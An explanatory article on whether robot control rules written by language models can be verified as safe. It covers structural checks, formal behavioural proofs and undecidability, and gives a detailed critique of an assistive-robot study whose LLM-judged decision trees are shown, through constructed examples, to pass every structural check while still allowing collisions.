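# Can robot code written by a language model be verified as safe? Structural checks, behavioural proof and expert review

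## What it means to check robot code written by a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code as well as prose, and some of that code now controls robots. In the simplest arrangement, someone describes a task in ordinary language, the model turns the description into rules before the robot moves, and the robot follows those rules without further input from the model. Robotics researchers call this approach code-as-policy. *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark for the approach, uses the term for systems in which a language model generates an executable control program.

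Before such a robot works near people, somebody has to check its rules, and that can mean two very different things. Software can confirm in a fraction of a second that a file of rules is complete and contains only permitted commands. Showing that a robot running those rules will not hurt anyone requires a description of the robot, the room and the people in it, and an argument that covers everything that could happen there.

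### How a model comes to write the rules

The rules come in several formats. In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a small language model to turn a task description and a list of the robot's possible actions into a behaviour tree (explained below), written as an XML file. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) used a model to write decision trees for an assistive robot. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used one to write Python controllers for a steel rolling mill. The model proposed a strategy and coded it, a simulator ran the code on eight scenarios and returned detailed scores, and the model revised its work.

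A language model may keep revising the code after the first version. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) describes a system in which the model rewrites the robot's entire controller between trials, using images and a record of what went wrong. Each rewrite produces a new set of rules, which a proof about the old set doesn't cover.

### Why fix the rules in advance

Current models can also drive a robot directly, choosing each movement from camera images. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the strongest models and found that cost and delay remain the main barriers to practical use. On ten simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions per run, or about one decision every two minutes. A decision tree answers in well under a millisecond, which matters if a person steps in front of the robot.

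Engineers usually give three other reasons for preferring a fixed tree: it is repeatable, readable and bounded. They are not equally strong.

Repeatability is the easiest to demonstrate. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a language model on a shared server can answer the same question differently even when it is set to always select the most probable next word. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Thinking Machines also shows how to rewrite the arithmetic to remove this effect, so an engineer could make the model repeatable.

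Readability is more a matter of opinion. *ORDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot planning, credits behaviour trees with making decision logic transparent to human operators. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, lists the advantages usually claimed for the format, including readability, and calls these claims questionable and somewhat subjective. Length may also matter, since a four-line tree is easy to read but a 400-line tree may not be.

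Boundedness seems the best of the three. A tree can only select from the actions in its leaves. *CommandSwarm* (2026), which deals with robot swarms, notes that software can parse a generated tree and reject it if it breaks the permitted syntax or names an action outside the permitted set. A fixed tree also takes much less computing time to analyse than a model that chooses every action itself. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) reports formal checks on such models. The checker had to query the model state by state, and those queries took up most of the running time.

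Fixing the rules in advance can lower performance. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two frontier models with the same robot tools on five simulated tasks. Complete programs written in advance succeeded in 24% of episodes, compared with 56% when the models chose each tool after seeing the result of the last. Half of that gap came from a single task, swapping blocks. Ge and colleagues still kept part of the benefit of fixed code by testing and freezing each tool before evaluation, leaving only the choice between tools to the model.

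### Two small examples

Here is a decision tree for the speed of a mobile robot in a kitchen. The "gap" is the distance to the nearest person.

```
if gap < 1.0 m                 then stop
else if gap < 2.5 m            then slow     (0.3 m/s)
else if carrying something     then medium   (0.6 m/s)
else                                fast     (1.0 m/s)
```

And here is a behaviour tree for the same robot, which decides what to do and leaves the speed to the rules above.

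```
Fallback
 ├─ Sequence
 │    ├─ Condition: is a person within 1 m?
 │    └─ Action: stop
 └─ Action: drive to the counter
```

A behaviour tree runs in repeated passes called ticks. Ingrand sets out the usual conventions. On each tick, a node reports success, failure or, for an action that takes time, running. A Sequence works through its children from left to right and fails as soon as one fails. A Fallback also goes left to right but moves on only when a child fails. So if nobody is near, the condition fails, the Sequence fails, and the Fallback starts the drive to the counter.

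A Fallback has two variants, and both give a valid file. The drawing doesn't show which one is used, but the choice determines what happens on the next tick. The reactive variant starts again from its first child on every tick, so it checks for the person again. The plain variant returns to the child that was running, so the robot drives all the way to the counter without repeating the check.

Each of these trees is a **policy**, a rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. For the plain Fallback, the observation has to include the tree's own record of which child was running. The decision tree is also a **deterministic policy**, because the same input always gives the same output. Determinism does not guarantee consistent or safe behaviour. A gap of 2.51 m gives fast and a gap of 2.49 m gives slow, so a little sensor noise can make the robot behave differently in what looks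 like the same situation. If a deterministic policy contains a dangerous rule, it will also produce the same dangerous action whenever the same input recurs.

A **structural check** tests whether the rules have valid syntax, complete branches and only permitted outputs. The decision tree passes because its two thresholds divide distances into three ranges, the carrying question doubles these to six cases, and each case ends in exactly one of four permitted speeds. **Behavioural safety** means that a robot running the rules in its real surroundings does not reach a state that can cause harm. Passing the structural check does not establish this, since the tree would still pass if the 1.0 m in its first line were changed to 0.01 m.

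### What a proof about behaviour needs

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, a method for verifying and repairing decision trees, write the property they want to prove in one line. In words: for every start state and every step up to n, the state stays in the safe set. In symbols:

∀ s₀ ∈ S₀, ∀ t ≤ n: sₜ ∈ S_safe, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))

The line has five ingredients, and a proof has to fix all of them. For the kitchen robot they might be these:

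- The **policy** π is the four-line decision tree, evaluated once a second.
- The **environment model** f is a description of physics, sensors and people. Here the person stands still, the robot drives straight at them, the sensor is exact, and the gap shrinks each second by the distance the robot travels.
- The **starting states** S₀ are all gaps from 3 to 5 metres.
- The **specification** is that the gap never falls below half a metre, which defines S_safe.
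- The **time horizon** n is ten steps.

This case is small enough to prove by hand. From 2.5 m or more, one second at full speed leaves a gap of at least 1.5 m. From anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 m, one second at slow speed leaves at least 0.7 m. Below 1.0 m the robot stands still. The gap therefore never drops below 0.7 m and the specification holds. (Reachability analysis automates this bookkeeping, computing every state the robot can get into from the starting set.)

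If the person walks towards the robot at one metre per second, the gap falls below half a metre within four steps from every one of those starting distances, even though the policy is unchanged. If the person stays still but we add one starting state, in which somebody steps out of a doorway 40 cm ahead, the specification fails at step zero. The result also depends on the sensor. In many programming languages, a comparison with a missing reading counts as false, so with a dead sensor this tree would pass over both distance tests and select medium or fast. König and colleagues list the same dependence among their method's limitations, since a proof applies to one policy and one model of the environment, and covers a bounded number of steps.

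A check that samples the robot's behaviour only at certain moments can miss violations between them. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, give the example of a small drone that is inside its safety corridor at every sampled moment but briefly leaves it in between. Similarly, suppose the specification requires the kitchen robot to stand still whenever a person is less than half a metre away, and a person one metre away approaches at 0.4 m/s. At the first tick the gap is 1.0 m, and the robot rolls slowly forward. By the second tick the gap is 0.3 m, and the robot stops. A check at the ticks would detect no violation, even though the robot was moving inside the forbidden distance for nearly a third of a second.

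### Why no tool can do this for every program

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that can correctly label every robot program "safe" or "unsafe". *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a form of the theorem that applies to any class of programs that depends only on what the programs compute, so that two programs with the same behaviour are both in the class or both out of it. An algorithm can decide membership for all programs only if the class is empty or contains every program. The underlying reason is the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. Take any program p and write a controller that runs p and then, if p finishes, drives into the nearest person. The controller is unsafe exactly when p finishes. A universal safety checker would therefore solve the halting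 problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It still allows proofs about particular programs, and complete methods for restricted kinds of program. Finite decision trees are among the most restricted kinds. They have no loops or memory, so a checker can follow every branch, as with the six cases above.

The problem returns when the tree is connected to a robot. The robot consults the tree repeatedly, which creates a loop, and each action changes the positions of things in the world, which serve as memory. Schilling and colleagues proved that this is enough to imitate any computer, even in the simplest possible physics, where the chosen action alone determines how the state changes. Without a time limit, therefore, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it reaches its goal while avoiding the forbidden states. With a time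 limit, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems quickly in every case. The number of sets of states to track can multiply by the number of leaves at each step, so four leaves and ten steps give up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. The kitchen example needed only three because most combinations never arise. Franco and Gershenson find the same pattern for software agents that call tools, where limits on running time, memory and the size of stored values make safety decidable in principle but intractable in general.

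Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) point out that if a machine's physics is complex enough, the question of which states it can reach is undecidable even with no controller attached. So in practice, engineers prove things about simplified models over limited periods.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish **verification**, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from **validation**, which is checking whether the specification is the right one. The proof about the kitchen robot was verification. Validation includes two questions that no calculation on the tree can answer: whether half a metre is enough for someone in a wheelchair, and whether the robot should count as unsafe when a person walks up to it while it stands still.

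If specifications only forbid things, a robot that never leaves its charging dock may satisfy all of them. Siboni and colleagues found a similar problem with model-written controllers for steel rolling. They automatically audited 174 controllers using code inspection, mathematical proofs and randomised tests, and proved key safety properties for every one. Yet the best controller stalled under operating conditions outside those used in the search for controllers. Neither the search score nor the proved properties had revealed the problem, and the team concluded that the specifications must also cover progress.

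A second gap in the same audit is arguably more worrying. Over 81 simulated test cases, the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for the team's simple hand-written controller. The audit missed no violations of its own rules, but those rules covered the actions the controller chose, while the limits applied to the forces those actions produced in the steel.

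## An assistive robot whose rules are written by one model and scored by another

Shankar and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh have built a system in which one language model writes a robot's rules and a second model, from another company, checks their form. The robot is for people with paralysis, who may not be able to move out of its way. When the team described the system in April 2026, they wrote that they had introduced the second model "to guarantee safety". They also documented the scoring rule in full and asked clinicians to review the results, so readers can judge how well each part of the evidence supports that claim.

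A person with a spinal cord injury may want a robot to stay further from the wheelchair than its default setting allows, and to approach more slowly. Researchers usually learn such preferences by repeatedly showing people two versions of the robot's behaviour and asking which is better, which is exhausting for someone with a severe motor impairment. The Pittsburgh system lets the person describe their preferences in their own words.

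### From a remark to a decision tree

The pipeline takes four inputs: the user's background (diagnosis, mobility aids and so on), the phases of the task, the robot settings that can vary, and a transcript of what the user said after watching the robot work at its default settings. The three settings in the study were movement speed, how often the robot notifies the user, and standoff distance (the gap the robot keeps from the user). Each setting has a short list of permitted values, such as low, medium and high.

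Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the rules in stages. A complaint that the robot was frighteningly fast leaves unclear when it should slow down, and whether the problem is a physical limitation or a feeling of being unsafe. Shankar and colleagues argue that translating such remarks straight into code often loses the intent. So in their first prompt, they have the model act as an occupational therapist and sort the remarks into the categories of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a standard vocabulary for how disability affects daily life. If a user dislikes having the robot on their left because it feels unsafe, the model files this under the user's values and beliefs. In the same prompt, the researchers instruct the model not to infer diagnoses that nobody has provided.

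A second prompt turns this profile into what the team calls beliefs, each with a default value, any IF/THEN exceptions, and a reason. In the team's example, for a user who has had a stroke, the standoff distance is medium by default and high when the robot approaches the user's side, because the user was uncomfortable with the robot entering their personal space. The model goes through the task one phase at a time, carries earlier beliefs forward, and ends with a single list.

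A third prompt converts the list into decision trees, one for each setting, in a text format for structured data called JSON. The stroke example would come out roughly like this:

```
{ "question": "Is the robot approaching the user's side?",
  "yes": "high",
  "no":  "medium" }
```

The robot receives the question and the two values, while the reason stays in the list of beliefs. Both the question and the values still need interpreting. Other software has to work out from the sensors whether the robot is approaching the user's side, and another file has to give "high" a value in metres. The team leaves this to a standard task planner, a program that turns high-level instructions into calls to the robot's existing functions.

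### Three criteria and a score out of 45

A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, so the system repeats the whole process ten times, producing ten candidate policy sets of three trees each. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 is the **LLM judge**, a language model that scores the output of another model. The team chose a different company's model to avoid preference leakage, the tendency of a model to favour text written by itself or a closely related model. This removes one source of bias but doesn't by itself make the judge an independent reviewer.

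The judge scores every tree on three criteria:

- **Atomic conditions.** Each question tests exactly one observable thing. "Is the robot near the user and carrying a plate?" violates this because it tests two.
- **Distinct branches.** Each question has an explicit path for yes and another for no. A question with only a yes path is a violation.
- **Valid closed logic.** Every path ends in a permitted value. A path that ends in "very slow", when the permitted speeds are low, medium and high, is a violation, and so is a path that ends in nothing.

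For each criterion the judge counts violations and converts the count to a score. No violations earns 5, one earns 4, two earn 3, three earn 2, and four or more earn 1. The total for a policy set Π is the sum over its trees πⱼ and the criteria c:

S(Π) = Σⱼ Σ_c Judge(πⱼ, c)

With three trees, three criteria and a top mark of 5, a perfect total is 45. The lowest possible total is 9.

The judge receives only the candidate trees, not a transcript of what the user said, and is prompted to ignore clinical logic. A tree that sends the robot quickly towards somebody who asked it to go slowly can therefore earn full marks. This deliberate choice is defensible because violations of form can be counted, while deciding whether a setting suits a particular person takes judgement. But errors made early in the pipeline go undetected. If speech recognition drops the word "not" from a user's remark, the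 resulting tree may still be perfectly formed.

Ordinary software can check for distinct branches and valid closed logic without a language model, and it will get the same answer every time. Atomicity is harder to check because the questions are in ordinary English, and one reason Shankar and colleagues give for using a judge is that such text is difficult to verify mathematically. But giving the judge all three criteria adds a risk of error to two checks that could have been exact.

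### How the system picks a winner

The system selects the policy set with the highest total score and breaks ties by choosing the one generated earliest. If none of the ten candidates has a perfect score, it stops and flags the policy for human review.

Only a set of rules that scores 45 points can go forward, and 45 is the maximum, so the winner is always the first candidate to get a perfect score. The ten runs are therefore ten attempts to pass a test of form. Once one candidate passes, a later one cannot win, even if it would suit the user much better.

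They also make human review unlikely. If half of all candidates scored perfectly and the runs were independent, the chance that all ten fell short would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Current models are good at producing valid JSON, so the real figure could be lower. Reviews are triggered by badly formed trees, and the pipeline has no step that calls in a person when a well-formed tree looks dangerous.

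### What the participants did

The researchers recruited ten adults, with an average age of 45, who had paralysis in both their arms and legs. Their conditions included spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. The task was a simulated meal preparation in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The robot, a Stretch 3 with a wheeled base and a telescoping arm, had to fetch objects and approach the user to put them down. The team excluded feeding and direct handovers.

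Participants watched recordings of the robot, filmed from above and from the user's point of view. During filming, an operator controlled the arm remotely (a "Wizard of Oz" setup), while the robot drove and communicated autonomously. Participants then gave their preferences in three ways, in varying order.

The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the free-form feedback took 6 minutes 16 seconds. A full set of paired comparisons would have required 153 choices, but participants completed only about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Free-form feedback also scored better than the comparisons on every part of a standard workload questionnaire, and it handled comments of 4 to 226 words. The sample of ten people is small, but the difference is large enough to be convincing.

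The advantage over the questionnaire is much less clear. Free-form feedback took two minutes longer. Participants rated it as less mentally and physically demanding, but their average ratings for effort and frustration were slightly higher, which the team attributes to one participant who had just done the paired comparisons. The questionnaire also has a safety advantage, because participants chose the settings themselves for seven situations and no model had to infer what they meant. Shankar and colleagues reply that somebody has to write a new questionnaire for every new robot or capability. That seems a fair point for a robot with dozens of settings, but with three, the questionnaire looks like the easier system to check.

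The team cites research that people can judge a robot from a video when the task is simple, including *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, a pooled analysis of 34 studies by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues. It found no significant difference between physical robots and robots on screens or in virtual reality, but the outcomes were how human-like the robot seemed, how socially present it felt and how engaged people were, not safety. The results varied between studies, and Esterwood and colleagues suggest that task complexity and user characteristics may explain some of the variation. The same group's more recent answer to whether a video is enough is "it depends", according to Hindi's summary in *Do robots need bodies?* (2026).

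Video is therefore a reasonable way to collect preferences, since viewers can tell that a robot looks too fast or comes too close. They can't learn from a video, however, that the robot's base catches on the footrest of their wheelchair.

### Forty-two beliefs without an error

Two experts tested the step from beliefs to trees by tracing all 42 beliefs from the ten participants by hand, and found every one correctly represented. Shankar and colleagues describe this 100% success rate as "proving safe translation from clinical reasoning to deterministic logic".

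Surgeons face the same statistical problem when they report a series of operations without a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend taking about 3/n as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for an event's true rate when it has not happened in n cases. For 42 cases this is 7.1%.

The rule follows from the chance of getting 42 correct translations in a row, which is (1 − p)⁴² if the true error rate is p and the cases are independent. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 6.9%. So a pipeline that got about one belief in fifteen wrong would still translate all 42 correctly about one time in twenty.

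The share of users affected could be higher than 7%, because each user has several beliefs, 4.2 on average. At an error rate of 6.9% per belief, about 26% of users would have at least one wrong rule. The true rate may well be far lower, but a run with no errors can't rule out a problem that affects as many as a quarter of users.

The test may also have been easy. Ten participants had three trees each, so the 42 beliefs were spread over 30 trees, an average of 1.4 per tree. Most of these trees were probably short. Longer trees leave more room for exceptions to conflict, and the team says that larger sets of parameters need further testing.

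The tracing started from the beliefs, so it couldn't detect a belief that was wrong about the user. The study relied on therapists and the users themselves to find those errors.

### The 360 damaged trees

To test the judge, the researchers inserted known numbers of structural faults into the final trees, which clinicians had already approved, producing 360 damaged versions. They compared the judge's scores with the correct scores under the rubric. The judge was right 96.94% of the time, with a mean absolute error of 0.0306 points.

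Those two figures add up to exactly one, so the average error equals the share of wrong scores. Because scores are whole numbers, this can happen only if every wrong score was off by a single point. Counting one score per tree, the judge made 11 mistakes in 360. This is a good result for a test of whether GPT-5.1 can count structural faults.

A one-point scoring error matters more when it changes whether a tree passes, though. If the judge gives a 3 instead of a 2, the tree is still rejected, but if it gives a 5 instead of a 4, a faulty tree goes to the robot. The overall accuracy figure combines both kinds of mistake.

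Repeated attempts make the second kind more serious. Suppose all ten candidates contain one structural fault, and the judge misses such a fault 3% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one faulty candidate gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. This example is pessimistic, since some or all of the judge's 11 mistakes may have been harmless, and ten faulty candidates in a row may be rare. But the error rate that matters for deployment is that of the whole selection procedure, which a test on one tree at a time doesn't measure.

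The bigger limitation is that the only faults tested were violations of the three criteria listed in the judge's prompt. The test included no well-formed trees with dangerous contents, such as a tree with its low and high speeds swapped. The 96.94% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the judge would detect such trees, and its instructions don't cover them.

### What the therapists and users approved

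Three occupational therapists with an average of six years' experience reviewed the system's work at two points. They were blinded, meaning the researchers withheld information that might have swayed their ratings.

The reviewers first rated the model's clinical reasoning on a five-point scale, and 93.3% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5. They complained that the model sometimes misused clinical terms, such as by calling a feature of the robot's hardware an "environmental factor". They also criticised its lack of foresight, because it didn't use a diagnosis to adjust settings until the user had complained about something.

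The complaint about foresight is relevant to safety because the pipeline builds its rules around what a user mentions after watching a video, so a hazard that nobody mentions may get no rule. The team designed the system to avoid guessing at people's medical needs, which is understandable, but a therapist visiting someone's home would look for dangers that the person hadn't thought of.

The same therapists then rated whether each final policy avoided physical and practical risks, and whether it matched the preferences the user had expressed. Shankar and colleagues report "90.0% consensus" and conclude in their abstract that independent clinical experts confirmed the policies to be safe. No other result in the study directly addresses physical risk.

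The therapists' 90% "consensus" most likely means the share of favourable ratings. The team also reports 86.7% "consensus" among users in support of the chosen settings, but each user rated a different policy, so they could not have been agreeing with each other. If three therapists answered two questions about ten policy sets, they gave 60 ratings, of which 54 would be favourable and six neutral or worse. The combined figure doesn't show whether those six concerned risk or preference, or whether several of them fell on the same policy. This is the most important information for a safety review, because one therapist's worry about one policy may be correct even if everyone else approved.

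A different measure, adjacent agreement, counts how often two raters come within one point of each other. The 90.0% would be weaker evidence if it measured adjacent agreement. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns that adjacent agreement is inflated on short scales. He would be surprised to see it fall below 90% on a scale with only a few points, such as 1 to 4. On a five-point scale, two people choosing at random would come within a point 52% of the time. High agreement also doesn't show that a policy is safe, since three therapists who all rated it as dangerous would agree perfectly.

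On either reading, the number reflects the opinions of three people who reviewed a set of rules. Those opinions are useful, since an occupational therapist is well placed to say whether a robot should keep away from a stroke patient's weaker side, and the judge's prompt excludes this knowledge. But the trees don't include braking distances or sensor blind spots, or define "medium" in metres, so even an experienced therapist can't use them to assess a collision risk that depends on those details.

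The users reviewed policies based on their own feedback, said they understood what the robot would do, and were largely willing to use it. Their approval is good evidence that the system captures their preferences, but it doesn't show that the policies are safe. People can prefer things that turn out to be risky, and these users had only seen the robot on video, running its default settings.

### The claim of a guarantee

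The study makes strong safety claims throughout. It promises to guarantee safety, and its conclusion states that structural validation ensures that the unpredictability of language models does not compromise "the strict safety requirements of human-robot interaction". The project page, Pitt Intelligent Systems Lab's *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)*, describes the output as "safe, deterministic control policies".

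In their limitations section, Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only people who could speak or type, and that speech recognition errors would carry through the system. The rules don't adapt over time unless the user asks for this. The team did not compare the resulting behaviour with policies from the other two methods. The evidence comes from one task without physical contact, so a task such as assisted feeding would need further tests.

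The largest gap is that the generated trees never controlled a physical robot, a step the team plans for future work. The team therefore did not measure how close a robot following the trees would come to a person, or whether its sensors could provide the data needed to answer the questions in them. In the kitchen proof's terms, the study has a policy π but no environment model f, no set of starting states and no specification of what must never happen, so it contains no claim about behaviour that anyone could prove or refute.

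The study still demonstrates feasibility, a word the team also uses. Its pipeline can turn a few sentences of feedback into tidy rules that users recognise as their own, with much less effort than paired comparisons.

### Can the robot's own limits provide the safety?

Shankar and colleagues argue that their design guards against physical harm by keeping the robot within safe kinematic limits, meaning limits on how it moves, whatever the language model writes. The trees only choose among preset values, and the robot's existing software carries out the movement.

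This argument has some merit. As with a fixed tree, the robot's options are bounded. As long as the planner enforces the list, no tree can specify a speed of ten metres per second. The Stretch also has its own protections. According to the *Robot Safety Guide* from its manufacturer, Hello Robot, the robot is light for its size, its main joints can sense contact, its firmware caps motor torque, and its software restricts fast driving when the arm is raised and extended.

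But the same guide gives reasons to doubt that these limits are enough. Users can change the speed and force limits to values that Hello Robot calls unsafe. Limiting speed also doesn't remove the danger from force. The joint that raises the arm can in theory push with nearly 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg object. A contact threshold normally stops it well before that, but the guide still warns that the robot can crush or trap parts of the body, topple onto someone or drive over a foot. The robot's sensors can detect the edge of a staircase, but they don't stop the base from driving off it.

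The hardware limits can make a collision less severe, but they don't cover most of what the trees decide. A cap on speed can't correct a standoff distance too short for a particular wheelchair, or a notification setting so low that the robot startles someone from behind. Even for speed, the limits allow "high" when the user needs "low".

Hello Robot's *Stretch 3 Hardware Guide* says the robot is for experienced research users and is not certified for general use in consumers' homes. The safety guide requires an experienced researcher to watch the robot at all times and be ready to stop it. The robot has a stop button on its head, which Hello Robot says is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop and carries no safety guarantee. The operator is supposed to keep this button within reach, but many of the people this system is meant to help could not press it.

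## Rules that pass every structural check and are still unsafe

The trees in the Pittsburgh study never controlled a robot, so nobody has seen what they would do near a wheelchair. An invented robot with simple numbers can show what might go wrong. Each of its three trees follows something the user said and would get full marks from the judge, but together they make the robot drive into her.

### Three good trees and a collision

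This example is constructed, and its numbers come from no real machine. The robot has the same three settings as the one in Pittsburgh, with physical values attached:

- Speed is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 metres per second (low, medium or high).
- Standoff is the distance from the user at which the robot starts to brake: 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0 m.
- Notification is how often the robot announces its movements.

After watching the robot, the user makes three remarks. Ordinary errands take too long, though she wants it to go slowly with hot food. It puts things down where she can't reach them. And the announcements get on her nerves, except when the robot is behind her. A language model turns these remarks into three trees:

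```
SPEED          Is the robot carrying something hot?   yes: low    no: medium
STANDOFF       Is the robot putting something down?   yes: low    no: high
NOTIFICATION   Is the robot behind the user?          yes: high   no: low
```

Every question tests one observable thing, each answer has a next step, and every path ends in a permitted value. The set of rules scores 45 out of 45.

To see what the robot does, we need its stopping distance. Suppose it takes half a second to react to a brake command (t) and then slows by 0.5 m/s every second (a). At speed v it covers v·t before the brakes act and v²/2a while they act:

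d = v·t + v²/2a

This gives 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 m at low speed, 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36 m at medium and 0.40 + 0.64 = 1.04 m at high. Doubling the speed doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

Now the robot brings a glass of cold water. The water isn't hot, so the speed is medium. The robot is putting something down, so the standoff is low. It starts to brake 0.30 m from the user but needs 0.36 m to stop, so it hits her at about 0.25 m/s.

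Neither tree is wrong by itself. Medium speed would be fine with a medium standoff, and a low standoff would be fine at low speed. Here is the result for every pair, assuming that the user sits still:

| | Braking starts at 0.3 m | Braking starts at 0.6 m | Braking starts at 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | stops 16 cm away | stops 46 cm away | stops 86 cm away |
| Medium speed | hits at 0.24 m/s | stops 24 cm away | stops 64 cm away |
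| High speed | hits at 0.80 m/s | hits at 0.66 m/s | hits at 0.20 m/s |

Four of the nine pairs end in a collision. The Pittsburgh scoring rule can't detect this because it adds up marks for each tree separately, without comparing trees.

Shankar and colleagues know that settings can interact. They give the example of a user who likes a fast robot and likes a silent robot, but strongly dislikes one that is both, because it might startle them. They use this to criticise older methods of learning preferences, which assume that people's choices are consistent. Yet their own pipeline writes a separate tree for each setting. The model could still coordinate the trees, since it writes them all from one list of beliefs. In the collision example above, one more question in the speed tree ("Is the robot putting something down?") would have prevented the collision. But no step in the pipeline tests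 whether the trees are coordinated.

### Twenty-seven trees with the same score

The problem isn't confined to pairs of trees. Take a single speed tree with three endings, or leaves:

```
Is the user within 1.5 m?
  yes: low
  no:  Is the robot carrying something?
         yes: medium
         no:  high
```

Now change the three values to any others from the permitted list. The questions are the same, so they are as atomic as before. The branches are the same, so they are as distinct as before. And every path still ends in a permitted value. If ρ stands for any such relabelling of a policy set Π, then

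S(ρ(Π)) = S(Π)

A tree with L leaves and k permitted values has up to k^L versions that a structural check can't tell apart. With three leaves and three values, there are 27. One is the tree above, and another makes the robot move fast when the user is close and slowly when it is alone on the far side of the room. Three trees of this size give 27³ = 19,683 versions of the policy set, all with perfect scores. A single tree with ten leaves and three values has 3^10 = 59,049 versions.

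The number is "up to" k^L because a strict checker might also reject trees that contain a pointless question, where both answers lead to the same value. That would cut the 27 trees to 18, but the tree that sets the highest speed near the user would still pass.

A more accurate judge therefore wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would give all 27 trees the same mark, just as a spelling checker passes both "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets". Generating more candidates wouldn't help either, since the selection rule doesn't favour safe versions over dangerous ones. Whether the robot gets a safe version depends on the model that wrote the tree and on anyone who reads it afterwards.

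An engineer could add a rule that the robot must never go faster near the user than it does elsewhere. This would reject 13 of the 27 trees, including the reversed one, but would still allow a tree that chooses high speed everywhere. The rule would also not be purely structural, because it depends on what "high" means and on why distance from a person matters.

### Missing questions, late readings and flickering answers

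A tree can have sensible values at every leaf and still lack a question it needs. None of the three cold-water trees has a question about whether the user is moving. At medium speed and medium standoff, the robot stops 24 cm from a user who sits still, but stopping takes 1.3 seconds, and a wheelchair rolling forward at only 0.2 m/s covers 26 cm in that time.

A tree is structurally complete if it has an outcome for every answer to the questions it contains. It may still be incomplete for the user's purposes because nobody included the right questions. Ladkin (1996), in *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control*, makes a similar distinction for the requirements of aircraft systems. Engineers can formally check whether requirements are consistent and unambiguous. He defines completeness as including all wanted behaviour and excluding all unwanted behaviour, and finds no firm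 criterion for it except in special cases such as a calculator, where mathematics defines the right answer.

Engineers instead have checklists and other rules of thumb. Ladkin mentions writing the requirements in two different notations and proving that the versions are equivalent, filling in gaps as they appear. This seems a good way to find something that only one version includes, but it won't find a hazard that the engineers forgot both times.

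A late distance reading causes a different problem, since the tree then gives the correct answer for where the user was earlier. At medium speed, each extra 0.1 s of delay reduces the margin by 4 cm, so a 0.6 s delay uses up all 24 cm. A structural check can't detect the delay because an old reading is still well formed.

Small problems can also add up. Suppose the reading is 0.3 s late and the wheelchair rolls forward at 0.1 m/s. Either problem alone would leave the robot more than 10 cm from the user. Together they reduce the distance by 28 cm, which is more than the margin.

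Finally, a tree can give the right output at every moment and still produce bad behaviour over time. Suppose the robot drops from medium to low speed within 1.2 m of the user. If it drives alongside her wheelchair at about that distance, a centimetre of sensor noise can switch the output between the two speeds several times a second, making the robot lurch while it carries a bowl of hot soup.

The usual fix is to use two thresholds, so that the robot slows down at 1.2 m and speeds up again only beyond 1.4 m. At 1.3 m, the right speed then depends on whether the robot was already going slowly, so the tree needs its own last output as an input. A checker that examines one evaluation at a time does not reveal that the single-threshold tree is missing this input.

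### What the check proves, and when that is enough

If the checker works correctly, every tree that passes gives exactly one permitted output for each combination of answers. So the planner never receives a blank or a word it can't interpret, two rules never give conflicting values for the same setting, and an engineer can list every possible output before the robot moves.

For some robots, this is all the evidence about the trees that anyone needs. Let V be the set of permitted combinations of settings. In the notation used earlier for the kitchen robot, the condition is:

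∀ s ∈ S_safe, ∀ v ∈ V: f(s, v) ∈ S_safe

In words, every permitted combination, applied in any safe state, leads to another safe state. A robot that starts in a safe state then stays in one. Its first output comes from V, so the next state is safe, and the same argument applies to each step after that. (A "safe state" has to take account of speed as well as position. A robot 10 cm from the user is safe if it is standing still, but not if it is moving at 0.4 m/s.)

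The policy π does not appear in this condition, so the proof holds for any structurally valid tree, including all 27 relabelled versions. It would also hold if the robot chose its settings at random. The guarantee comes entirely from the limits on the settings, and the structural check only confirms that the trees stay within them.

The invented robot fails the condition, but its designer could fix this by removing the high speed and raising the shortest standoff to 0.4 m. That leaves six combinations, and in each of them the robot stops short of a user who sits still. The smallest gap is 4 cm, so a real design would need a larger margin.

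Another option is to keep all the settings and add an interlock, a fixed rule that the trees can't change. The robot would start to brake at the chosen standoff or at its stopping distance plus 10 cm, whichever is greater. With the cold water, it would start to brake at 46 cm instead of 30 and stop 10 cm from the user. Somebody still has to prove that the interlock works, using a model of the brakes, the sensor and the user, but one proof would cover every tree that a language model might later write.

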